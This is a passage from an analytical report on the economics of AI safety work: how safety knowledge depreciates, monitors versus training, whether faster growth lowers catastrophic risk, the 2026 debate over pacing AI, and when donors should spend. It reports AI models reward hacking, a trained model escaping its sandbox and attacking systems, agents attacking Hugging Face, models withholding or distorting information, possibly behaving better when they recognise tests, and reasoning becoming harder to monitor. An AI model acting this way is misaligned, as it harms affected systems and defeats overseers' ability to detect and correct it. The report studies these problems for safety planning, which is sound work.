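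Some of the work done by the company's temporarily reassigned engineers will last. They cut the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems, made the computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default and retired old infrastructure. Temporary staff suit this kind of work, but they can't provide daily monitoring after they return to their products.

Neither this account nor OpenAI's posts on pacing and on the safety of its GPT-6 Astra model separate safety budgets or staff into research and upkeep. The figure of 150 engineers counts people who changed jobs, and the 20% is a share of running costs, not of safety spending. These documents therefore don't show how much money adds to a lasting stock of knowledge.

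### Monitors that Anthropic kept rebuilding

Anthropic's effort to catch reward hacking is a well-documented case of safety work that must be repeated. Reward hacking means earning a reward in training without doing the task, for example by fooling the program that grades the answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, tended to do this, and Anthropic noticed only late in the model's training.

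Anthropic built monitors and extended them with each generation of models. They started as a handful of automatic classifiers and became a system that reviewed every training environment (a set of tasks and the rules for scoring them). In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking.

By spring, teams were producing environments faster than the system could check them, and a person had to judge each one it flagged. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and returned them to use only after repairs. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

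Anthropic's checks for reward hacking fell behind because the amount to check grew faster than its capacity, not because it had forgotten how to find reward hacking or cut the work. If the number of environments doubles and the number of reviews stays the same, the share reviewed falls by half. Holding upkeep spending constant while AI use grows therefore reduces protection.

### Knowledge that depends on the current kind of model

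Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading these steps can reveal mistakes or bad intentions before they cause harm. In mid-2025, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues signed a paper on the value of chains of thought for safety, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

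The method soon became part of other safety research. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) presents experiments conducted with the safety organisation Apollo Research. Their results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. The method also proved useful in a real emergency in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one of the investigations, wrote that it would have been much harder without the agents' reasoning, Infobae reports.

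In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that monitoring became harder again with the next version in November.

OpenAI still requires this monitoring, studies what keeps reasoning readable, and says that researchers also need auditing techniques that don't depend on it. But the value of what researchers have learned about reading a model's reasoning now depends on whether future models' reasoning stays readable. About a year passed between the 2025 paper and OpenAI's warning, but that isn't enough to estimate a depreciation rate, because nobody has measured how much of the method's protective value was lost.

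The loss is also partly a choice, because a company can keep this knowledge useful for longer by avoiding training that teaches AI models to hide their reasoning. Anthropic tries to do so, although it found in 2026 that it had accidentally trained on the reasoning in a fraction of its runs. The value of d therefore depends partly on how companies build their next AI models, whereas economic models usually treat it as a property of the knowledge itself. A planner could keep d low, for example by accepting a less capable AI model whose reasoning people can still follow.

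Tests can become obsolete too, for example when models reach the top score and the test can no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached this point by August 2026, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

A test can also miss a danger because earlier models never showed it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long-running tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests did not cover. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from those failures. Anthropic's pre-release checks also gave no warning of the misbehaviour that later led to security incidents. The company then added tests for it, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. These new tests help against known failures,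 but the next kind of model may fail differently.

### Knowledge that carries over

Some training methods have outlasted the models they were developed for. In late 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it responds. OpenAI used it to improve how o1 and o3 answered unsafe requests. In 2025 it built GPT-5's safety training on the same method, and rewarded safe and useful answers rather than just correct refusals.

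In experiments with Apollo Research, OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against scheming, then measured how often they deliberately withheld or distorted important information. The rate fell about thirtyfold for both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised they were being tested.

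OpenAI's September 2026 overview still reports how safely GPT-6 Astra responds to unsafe requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, both of which GPT-5's training aimed to improve. The overview doesn't name the training method, so the documents are better evidence that the goal survived than that every step of the method did. Still, an approach that started with o1 and was the basis for GPT-5's training has lasted longer than many individual tests.

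The method's results do not carry over automatically, so each new model needs its own training and testing, even if the company already knows how to do both. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 was less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules) and that OpenAI had to adjust when the model refuses.

It is also unclear how long training effects last within one model. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements its automated researchers produced would survive extensive further training on other tasks. If later training erased them, the method could remain useful even though the effects of each application lasted only weeks.

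Researchers may also be able to reuse a training method on a later model but be less able to check whether it worked. OpenAI measured the thirtyfold reduction partly by reading the models' reasoning, so this check would be weaker if researchers couldn't read a later model's reasoning reliably.

Explanations of why models misbehave may last longer than any method. Anthropic suspected that rewarding cheating during training makes models more willing to do harm elsewhere. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to get a better score. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several publicly available models.

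This was one experiment on one company's models, and Anthropic says that such environments are not the only cause of misalignment. But if the finding holds for other models, any laboratory could use it to decide where to send its reviewers, which would save effort with every new set of environments.

### Fitting the seat belt and fastening it

Economists who study accident law distinguish between durable and nondurable precautions. Fitting a seat belt is a durable precaution because the carmaker installs it once, while fastening it is nondurable because the driver must do it on every trip. Neither precaution works without the other, so they are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable.

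Mark Grady proposed a theory of nondurable precautions in 1988. De Mot and Depoorter's *Technology & Torts* (2010) amended it with a formal model of memory costs, the effort of remembering to take a precaution each time. Companies face a similar problem in keeping their safeguards running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had classifiers to stop its models helping with biological weapons but did not run them on its contractors' chats for eleven months. Running the classifiers by default could have protected those chats without anyone having to remember to turn them on, whereas improving the classifiers would not have helped.

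Court decisions offer some indirect evidence of how durable precautions change the causes of the accidents that remain. Grady (1994) observes in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error* that US courts infer negligence when a commercial airliner crashes without explanation, but less readily when a small private plane does. This may be because airliners have so much durable safety equipment that the crashes that still happen are more likely to result from a missed check.

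If so, better safety technology does not make upkeep less important. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 only partly fit this pattern. Someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside company's test environment, but Anthropic also blames its models' willingness to take harmful actions.

Durable precautions can also make further durable precautions less valuable. Shavell (2007) argues in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* that past compliance with a legal rule tends to reduce the social benefit of changing it. For example, requiring slightly better seat belts prevents few extra deaths if every car already has good ones. Similarly, a laboratory with strong sandboxes may gain little from slightly improving their design, but a lot from checking their settings before every test.

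A simple formula shows when AI safety knowledge and upkeep are complements:

h = h₀ × (1 − a) × (1 − w × q)

Here h₀ is still the unprotected hazard rate, and a is the share of dangerous actions that better training prevents. Monitoring covers a share w of the remaining AI activity and stops a share q of the dangerous actions it covers. The formula is an illustration, not a published model.

Knowledge about detection makes each year's upkeep more effective. Suppose training has not yet prevented any dangerous actions, and monitors stop 40% of those they cover. Extending coverage by ten percentage points then removes 4% of the original hazard. If research raises the share stopped to 80%, the same extension removes 8%.

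Knowledge about training, by contrast, reduces the benefit of extending monitoring coverage. If better training prevents half of all dangerous actions, the same extension of coverage removes only half as much hazard, because fewer dangerous actions are left to catch. Training methods and monitoring are therefore partly substitutes.

In the earlier mixed model, workers apply accumulated knowledge, so more knowledge makes each worker more effective but also leaves less hazard to remove. More knowledge therefore raises the value of another worker only until protection has removed about 56% of the hazard. After that, it lowers that value.

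The formula also shows why behaviour and detection must be judged together. If monitors cover everything and stop 80% of dangerous actions, a fifth of the hazard remains. A new model that attempts half as many dangerous actions leaves the same hazard if monitors stop only 60% of them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. This is encouraging, but it could reflect better behaviour, weaker detection or both.

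### What to fund first

A hypothetical company has ten units of safety money a year for five years. Each unit it spends on upkeep lets it monitor a tenth of its AI activity. Its monitors initially stop half of the dangerous actions they cover. Research raises this share from the following year onward, but with diminishing returns: one unit of money raises it by five percentage points, and four units raise it by ten. Without protection, the hazard rate is 1% a year. The example leaves out better training.

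The table shows how many of the ten units the company should spend on research each year to minimize cumulative risk. The rest goes to upkeep. In the second row, a new kind of model causes the monitors to lose 30% of their effectiveness every year.

| Detection knowledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Cumulative risk | Risk with no research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries over fully | 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.2% | 2.5% |
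| Loses 30% a year | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 3.4% | 3.6% |

The company should do most of the research early when knowledge lasts, because early research improves monitoring in every later year. When knowledge ages quickly, the company should spread the research fairly evenly until near the end. Research falls to zero in year 5 only because the example ends there. A company that expects to keep running AI systems would have a reason to continue the research.

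Upkeep receives most of the money in every year of both plans, but this depends on the monitors already working fairly well. If the monitors initially stop only 30% of dangerous actions and knowledge lasts, the best plan spends about nine of the first ten units on research. Splitting the first year's money equally is almost as good and avoids leaving most of the company's systems unmonitored for a year.

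Lasting research is also worth more when a company uses more AI. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of running models, as OpenAI estimates, a company that spends $1 billion a year on running monitored models would pay another $200 million for monitoring. Research that halved this overhead would save $100 million a year, or $200 million if AI use doubled, and the research would cost the same in both cases. The faster a company expects its AI use to grow, the more it should spend early on detection methods that will still work on its later models.

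## Whether faster growth still lowers risk when safety must accumulate

A society can influence how fast dangerous technology arrives as well as how much it spends on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth usually improves the chance of long-term survival, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. Many people assume slower growth is safer because it gives safety work more time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument holds when protection comes from current spending or advances along with other technology, but it can fail when safety knowledge needs calendar time to build up.

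### Less time at each dangerous level

The simplest version of the argument leaves out policy and lets the hazard rate depend only on the level of technology, A. To get from today's technology to a safer level, a society has to pass through every level in between. The risk it runs at each level is the hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there, so cumulative risk is

X = ∫ h(A) / A' dA

where A' is the speed at which technology advances. If a society takes 50 years to cross a range of technology with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, it adds 0.1 to its cumulative risk. If it advances twice as fast, it adds only 0.05.

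If the hazard rate never falls fast enough at higher levels, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster can't make long-term survival less likely. Stopping can make it less likely, because the hazard rate then stays where it is forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that returning to the technology of 1924 would not remove the danger. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but the world would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and enough repeats of the past century would presumably end in catastrophe.

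Safety policy strengthens the argument for faster growth in two ways. Faster growth brings forward the falling half of the existential risk Kuznets curve, when people are rich enough to pay for a lot of safety. Faster expected growth also makes the future more valuable, so the planner has reason to protect it more strictly now.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example is a sudden leap in today's technology to the level it would otherwise reach in ten years. The society skips the risk of those ten years:

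0.001 × ∫ e^(0.02t) dt = 0.011

with the sum running from year 0 to year 10. The chance of long-term survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points from 65%. On the day of the leap, the hazard rate jumps from about 0.10% to 0.12% a year, so people at the time might well think the leap was a mistake. But they would have faced the higher rate in ten years anyway.

A permanent change in growth matters much more. Doubling the growth rate from today onward would at least halve the remaining cumulative risk in the simulation, raising the chance of survival to 80% or more. But if technology grew by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, the hazard rate would fall too slowly and catastrophe would be certain.

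Faster growth still lowers risk less than greater patience does. In the long run of the simulation, doubling the level of technology lowers the hazard rate at any given date by about 13%, while halving the planner's discount rate lowers it by 43%.

In the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, one reader objected that stagnation might be better if today's hazard is low and the peak ahead is very high. This objection makes sense for someone who cares mostly about the next few centuries, but not for someone who cares about the whole future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that growth can shorten a civilisation's expected life when gamma is below 1. At a gamma of 0.5, for example, growth would eventually cut the expected wait for a catastrophe from 1,000 years to 200.

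### Protection that improves only with time

The argument requires everything that affects the hazard rate to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't:

h(t) = A(t) / (1 + t)²

A(t) = (1 + t)^k

The denominator stands for policies and tools that improve with calendar time, however fast technology grows. A larger k means faster growth. As long as k is below 1, cumulative risk is

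∫ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt = 1 / (1 − k)

with the sum running from today to infinity.

| k | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | Infinite | 0 |

The survival figures are low because the hazard rate starts at 100% per unit of time. A smaller starting value would raise all of them except the last, because catastrophe is certain for any starting value when k is 1 or more.

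With a k of 0.9, the society passes through four times its starting level of technology about six times as fast as with a k of 0.5. But it gets there much earlier, with less protection, and faces a hazard rate nearly 12 times as high. The risk it runs at that level therefore almost doubles.

Serial safety research follows the same pattern. The 25-year chain of research in Soares's example finishes in year 25 however rich the society has become, and faster growth only means that more dangerous technology exists by then. The counterexample is extreme, though, because it assumes that technology never speeds up safety work. Faster computers and better instruments would shorten at least some of the steps.

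### Whether safety research speeds up too

Trammell and Aschenbrenner address part of this problem in a footnote about their earlier model, in which scientists build up safety technology. In that model, acceleration means faster population growth, which supplies more researchers to every field. Their numerical estimates suggest that acceleration still lowers cumulative risk, or at least does not raise it. Civilisation follows roughly the same path of technology, only faster, and the planner moves people into safety work because the future is more valuable.

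This shows that accumulation alone does not overturn their result. But the evidence comes from simulations, not a proof. The earlier model also gives safety research and consumption research the same parallelisation exponent, lambda, so adding people speeds up both fields equally unless the planner moves researchers between them. The main dispute is whether safety research can speed up as much as dangerous technology.

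A simple illustration shows how much it matters. Suppose new technology pushes the hazard rate up by a share a each year, while growing safety knowledge pushes it down by a share b. If b is larger than a, cumulative risk is

X = h₀ / (b − a)

where h₀ is today's hazard rate. With an h₀ of 0.1%, an a of 2% and a b of 3%, cumulative risk is 0.1, which means a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. If technology then advances m times as fast and safety research n times as fast, cumulative risk becomes

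X = h₀ / (n × b − m × a)

Doubling both speeds halves the risk. Doubling only the speed of technology makes the hazard rate rise forever. The faster pace lowers risk if

(n − 1) × b > (m − 1) × a

Safety research therefore doesn't have to speed up quite as much as technology. With these numbers, if technology goes twice as fast, risk falls as long as safety research goes more than 1.67 times as fast.

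Now suppose the number of researchers doubles in every field, and lambda is 0.75 for technology, so technology advances 1.68 times as fast. The table shows what happens at different lambdas for safety research, assuming both fields keep up their new pace permanently.

| Lambda for safety research | Pace of safety research | Cumulative risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra researchers | 1 | 0.10 | 9.5% |
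| 0.75 | 1.68 | 0.06 | 5.8% |
| 0.6 | 1.52 | 0.08 | 8.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.11 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 0 (calendar time only) | 1 | Infinite | Certain |

Extra researchers reduce risk only if lambda for safety is above about 0.55. Below that, a planner could move people from technology to safety, but a low lambda means that extra people add little there.

AI could create the same imbalance. In the earlier example, where AI speeds up a larger share of capability research than of safety research, capability research goes 3.6 times as fast and safety research 2.2 times as fast. With the same a and b, the hazard rate would then rise by about 0.6% a year instead of falling by 1%.

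A temporary lag in safety knowledge does much less harm than a permanent one. Suppose technology jumps ahead ten years and safety knowledge does not. If safety research stays ten years behind, cumulative risk rises from 0.1 to 0.122. If researchers can work at twice their usual pace for the next ten years and catch up, cumulative risk falls to 0.092, close to the 0.090 it would reach if safety knowledge had jumped ahead too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion that faster growth lowers risk therefore still holds in a stock model if extra spending can make up for lost time, but it may not hold if much of the research must be done in sequence.

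### When the experiments are the danger

Transition risk comes from developing a technology, so the speed of development itself can be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard rate as

h = c × A^α × (A')^ζ × x^β

Zeta (ζ) is the percentage by which the hazard rate rises when technology advances one percent faster. If safety policy stays the same, advancing twice as fast multiplies the risk incurred in reaching each new level of technology by 2^(ζ−1). This risk falls by 29% if zeta is 0.5 and rises by 41% if it is 1.5.

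If zeta is 1, the speed of growth makes no difference to the risk. Jones made this assumption in an earlier model that he compared to Russian roulette, where each new technology is one pull of the trigger. Faster growth brings the pulls closer together, but only stopping reduces their number.

Zeta might be above 1 if safety knowledge has to accumulate. Laboratories that run ten dangerous experiments in sequence can learn from a near miss in the third before they start the fourth, which they can't do if they run all ten at once.

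Once the planner is spending on safety, faster progress lowers transition risk under much broader conditions. The limit on zeta rises from 1 to 1 + β / (γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. This is partly because one safety measure can protect against several experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses, for example, helps whether one laboratory is working with dangerous pathogens or ten are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their equation overstates this benefit, since each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. The higher limit applies only after safety spending begins, and in their main simulation, that happens about 25 years from now.

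The December 2025 version combines state risk and transition risk. In its abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below this rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. According to a passage quoted by 2PM, the rate can be finite if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

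For example, suppose state risk is constant and transition risk quadruples when growth doubles. The safest growth rate is where the two risks are equal. If both are 0.1% a year at 2% growth, the safest rate is 2%. If experiments are four times as dangerous, the safest rate is 1%. Above the safest rate, faster growth raises total risk, so Smith's conclusion in his commentary for 2PM that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to danger holds only below that rate. If protection also needs calendar time, the safest rate is lower still, because a slower society has more safety knowledge by the time it reaches each level.

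### The 2026 dispute over slowing AI

Some people have used the 2024 paper to argue against slowing AI development. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to the risks. It ends by suggesting that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk. The ten-step argument assumes that the steps that make AI safe can be completed four times as fast, which believers in serial time deny.

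The paper concerns an acceleration of technology as a whole. It states that delaying one dangerous technology while supporting a protective one may well lower risk, and that it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. A slowdown in AI alone could therefore be compatible with its results, though less so if the slowdown also held back medicine and other protective technology that depends on AI.

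In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories say the world lacks such tools (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they do not call for a stop or a pause. Their reason for wanting the tools is that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

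That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up. He believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to advance alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His plan is to place outside evaluators in each company, set common standards and limits on the pace among companies in democratic countries, and then attempt global coordination.

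Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that Amodei considers the pause others proposed in 2023 premature because the models of the time could not deceive people or act as coherent agents. Amodei writes that studying their alignment risks was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers far more. If he is right, a year's delay produces more safety knowledge now than it would have in 2023.

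OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk supported the call for the AI industry to slow down. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would reduce misuse, but it would not give researchers more time before dangerous systems exist inside companies. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were part of an OpenAI test, not a public product.

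Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei does want the United States and its allies to keep their lead, and he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips.

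Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for AI legislation, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. In the Russian roulette model, where the odds are fixed, slowing down without stopping does not reduce the overall risk. A slower pace helps only if people use the time to make each step safer.

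In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz criticises Amodei for assuming that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He also argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to race by racing itself. If so, Amodei's own company helped use up some of the time he wants to regain.

### What a year of delay buys

If every leading company kept its AI systems at their current level for a year and then continued as before, the world would spend an extra year exposed to current dangers before it could benefit from better AI. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a one-year pause in all technology would add about 0.1% to cumulative risk and lower the chance of survival by less than 0.1 percentage points. A pause in AI alone should add less risk, because other protective technology would keep improving.

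In a flow model, nothing offsets this cost, because the world faces the next generation of AI no better prepared than before.

In a stock model, the extra year adds to safety knowledge, but the benefit depends on how much knowledge already exists. The table uses the earlier example, in which a society starts with no safety knowledge and produces 10 results a year, d is 10%, and the hazard rate is proportional to 1/K².

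| Years of research before the danger arrives | Safety knowledge (K) | K after one more year | Reduction in the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 26 | 51% |
| 10 | 63 | 67 | 10% |
| 20 | 86 | 88 | 3% |

If the next stage of AI carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, as in Jones's baseline, a year's delay removes about 0.5 percentage points of risk for the youngest field, which well outweighs the extra 0.1% of exposure. After ten years of research, the benefit and harm of the delay are about equal, and after twenty, it does more harm than good. At a 5% risk, the delay is worthwhile in all three cases.

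More funding can sometimes replace the delay. If research rises with the square root of its funding, the field with two years left could reach nearly the same K on time by doubling its budget for both years. This would avoid the extra exposure, but only if enough researchers could work in parallel.

If the research is serial, more funding can't replace an extra year of work, and the value of a year's delay depends on how far the work is from completion. In Soares's example of a 25-year project, a one-year delay lets the project finish just in time if AGI would otherwise arrive in 24 years. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 20 years, the project is still four years short after the delay, so the extra year helps only if partial results are useful.

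A delay may be most valuable once AI systems can do safety research. In the earlier example where AI makes both safety and capability research ten times faster, the period in which AI can safely help lasts less than four months and yields three years of safety progress. If companies halve the pace of capability research during this period, it lasts about seven months and yields six years of safety progress, so a delay of less than four months adds three years of progress.

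The gain disappears if the slowdown also halves the pace of safety research, for example because a limit on computing power applies to both capability and safety research. A rule meant to give safety research more time should therefore restrict capability research and leave automated safety research running. Waiting is also more dangerous at this stage than today, because systems that can do advanced research could probably do more harm if they escaped control.

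All of these gains require the leading companies to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company might prefer a general slowdown but fears losing ground if it slows alone. A company with a three-month lead can delay a dangerous capability by at most three months before a rival reaches it. Similarly, companies in democratic countries can together delay it only by as much as their lead over everyone else.

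## When to spend if the date and form of the danger are unknown

A slowdown gives safety work more time, but funders must still decide what to fund during it, usually without knowing when the danger will arrive or what form it will take. Ord's essay comparing deep research to building a skyscraper also discusses nearsightedness, which favours later work, and course setting, self-improvement and growth, which favour earlier work.

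### Nearsightedness

The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell which work will help against it. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI was not the most important danger, that regulation mattered more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. If she had waited, she could have aimed her effort better.

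Suppose there is a chance n each year that present work turns out to be irrelevant. Work done T years before the danger arrives then keeps this share of its expected value:

(1 − n)^T

If n is 10% and T is ten years, the share is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He expected most of the AI risk to be 25 to 35 years away, and an n of about 6% to 9% would remove nine tenths of the value over that time. But he also allowed for better tools and duplicated work, so the chance of irrelevance alone could be lower.

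Uncertainty about the form of the danger is a reason to delay research that would help with only one version of it, such as a study of an AI design that may never be built. It is a much weaker reason to delay building up money, trained people and political influence, because a society can direct those at whatever the danger turns out to be.

The formula is the same as for a stock of knowledge that depreciates at 10% a year, so planners can easily count the same loss twice. Estimates of depreciation for business research already include work that became irrelevant when technology changed. A planner who takes 10% a year from those estimates and subtracts another 10% for nearsightedness would conclude that ten-year-old work keeps only 12% of its value instead of 35%.

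One way to separate the problem of knowledge going out of date from nearsightedness is to ask whether the danger already exists. Knowledge about an existing danger can go out of date, but researchers can see what they are dealing with. Nearsightedness adds a further loss only when the danger is still to come, and that loss reflects only the chance that the work never fits the danger.

If a donor funds work that others would have done anyway, the donor has wasted money but society still has the knowledge, so the loss belongs in the donor's calculation and not in the depreciation rate. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that AI companies have commercial reasons to do some safety research themselves, so outsiders who do similar work usually change the total level of safety very little, while policy advocacy and more ambitious safety research change it more.

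The 10% figure is only an illustration. Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* describes a project's plan to estimate nearsightedness from history by checking how well people had predicted which measures would help against coming challenges.

### Work that gains from an early start

Course setting means steering a field while its direction is still easy to change. Suppose a field spends $100 million a year for 20 years, and a fifth of this goes to the wrong problem. If a study reveals the mistake after one year, the field can redirect $380 million, but if the same study comes after 15 years, it can redirect only $100 million. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one danger when it should be training people who could work on several.

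This supports early spending on strategy research, forecasting and small experiments that test whether a danger is real. *We need unhobbled donors* applies the same reasoning to politics, where early money can influence what advocacy groups ask for and whether AI safety remains a nonpartisan issue. But people who choose a direction early can't see far ahead either, so the earliest studies are the most likely to be misleading.

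Self-improvement includes training, better management and anything else that makes people or organisations permanently more effective without much upkeep. A researcher with ten years left before the danger arrives can spend one of them on training and get more done overall if it makes her at least 11% more productive. With only three years left, she needs a 50% gain. Money for courses, management and preventing an organisation's collapse therefore does the most good early.

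Growth means using resources now to have more of them later, for example by investing money or recruiting people who will recruit others. Ord thought an early hour of recruitment could produce a hundred hours of later work. A hundredfold increase over 25 years requires growth of about 20% a year.

The effective altruism community, which tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, has funded much of the work on AI safety. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note labelled as rough, estimates that the community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources multiply by 2.6 to 9.3 in ten years. The return on one more hour of recruitment could be much lower, because the community would have grown somewhat without it.

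Growth also slows once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to persuade. Ord warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

In 2014 he concluded that the next decade should go mostly to course setting, self-improvement and growth, and later decades to research on specific dangers. He made an exception for early research that helps those three goals. A field that produces no research has trouble attracting donors and academics, and its members may not find out which problems matter.

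### Why early dates deserve extra weight

Ord later added a note about an argument he had missed, from *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015). Cotton-Barratt argues that if a danger arrives early, few people will have had time to work on it, so each extra piece of work makes a larger difference.

Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. Then doubling the total work from 10 units to 20 raises the chance of success by about as much as doubling it from 100 to 200. One extra unit therefore raises the chance about ten times as much when the total is 10 as when it is 100.

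He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years later, counting from 2015. The value of an extra unit of early-date work, divided by the value of an extra unit of later-date work, is

(p₁ / p₂) × (q₁ / q₂) × (r₂ / r₁)

The subscript 1 stands for the early date and 2 for the later one. For each date, p is its probability, q is the relevance of today's work to it, and r is the total work that people will have done by then. The factor q accounts for nearsightedness.

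Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By their median answers, the early date was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, but today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early date, which would also receive a tenth as much work in total. The product is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work was about three times as valuable if aimed at the early date.

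The individual answers varied so much that multiplying the lowest estimates gives 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives about 150. The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If total progress grew with the square root of the work done, the last factor would be 3.2 instead of 10, and the two dates would be almost equally good targets.

Cotton-Barratt's second model includes growth of the field. If extra work today attracts more work tomorrow, a 1% boost now still means 1% more work in 40 years, and the boost is equally useful at either date. The comparison then depends only on the probabilities and on how much work each problem has already received:

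0.22 × 3 = 0.66

On these estimates, work aimed at the later date is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thinks the reality is somewhere between the two models. Together, the models suggest aiming direct research at early dates and recruitment at later ones.

### What a year of saving gains and risks

A donor who saves money for a year earns a return, i, and avoids a year's loss of relevance, n. (If the research would also depreciate, n should include both losses, each counted once.) But there is a chance p that the danger arrives during the year, and then the donor has missed the chance to help. As a simple illustration, waiting a year is better if

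(1 − p) × (i + n) > p × k

Here k, which reflects Cotton-Barratt's argument, is the value of a unit of research if the danger arrives this year, divided by the expected value of a unit done next year if it doesn't. The table assumes a 5% return and an n of 10%.

| k | Waiting is better if the chance of arrival this year is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1.5% |

A donor might think the danger has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, with a constant yearly chance until it arrives. That yearly chance is about 7%, so the donor should save if k is 1 and spend if k is 3. Much of the disagreement about saving is therefore about how neglected an early danger would be, as well as when it will arrive.

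The formula assumes that money will be as easy to spend next year as this year. Because returns diminish as more is spent in a single year, some spending should happen now even if waiting looks better on average.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models a donor who decides once a decade how much to spend and invests the rest. If the median date for AGI is 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, spending starts at 5% a year, and if it is 100 years away, the donor spends nothing for the first 50 years.

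These low rates depend on the assumptions that the donor can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so waiting creates no backlog, and that money left over after AGI arrives safely is still valuable. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the best plan was to spend much more each decade.

In practice, donors who save too long may be unable to spend the money well. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that new organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers and AI companies, and that extra money may be of little use by 2028 or 2029 if AI advances quickly. It concludes that current donors lose much less by giving too early than by giving too late.

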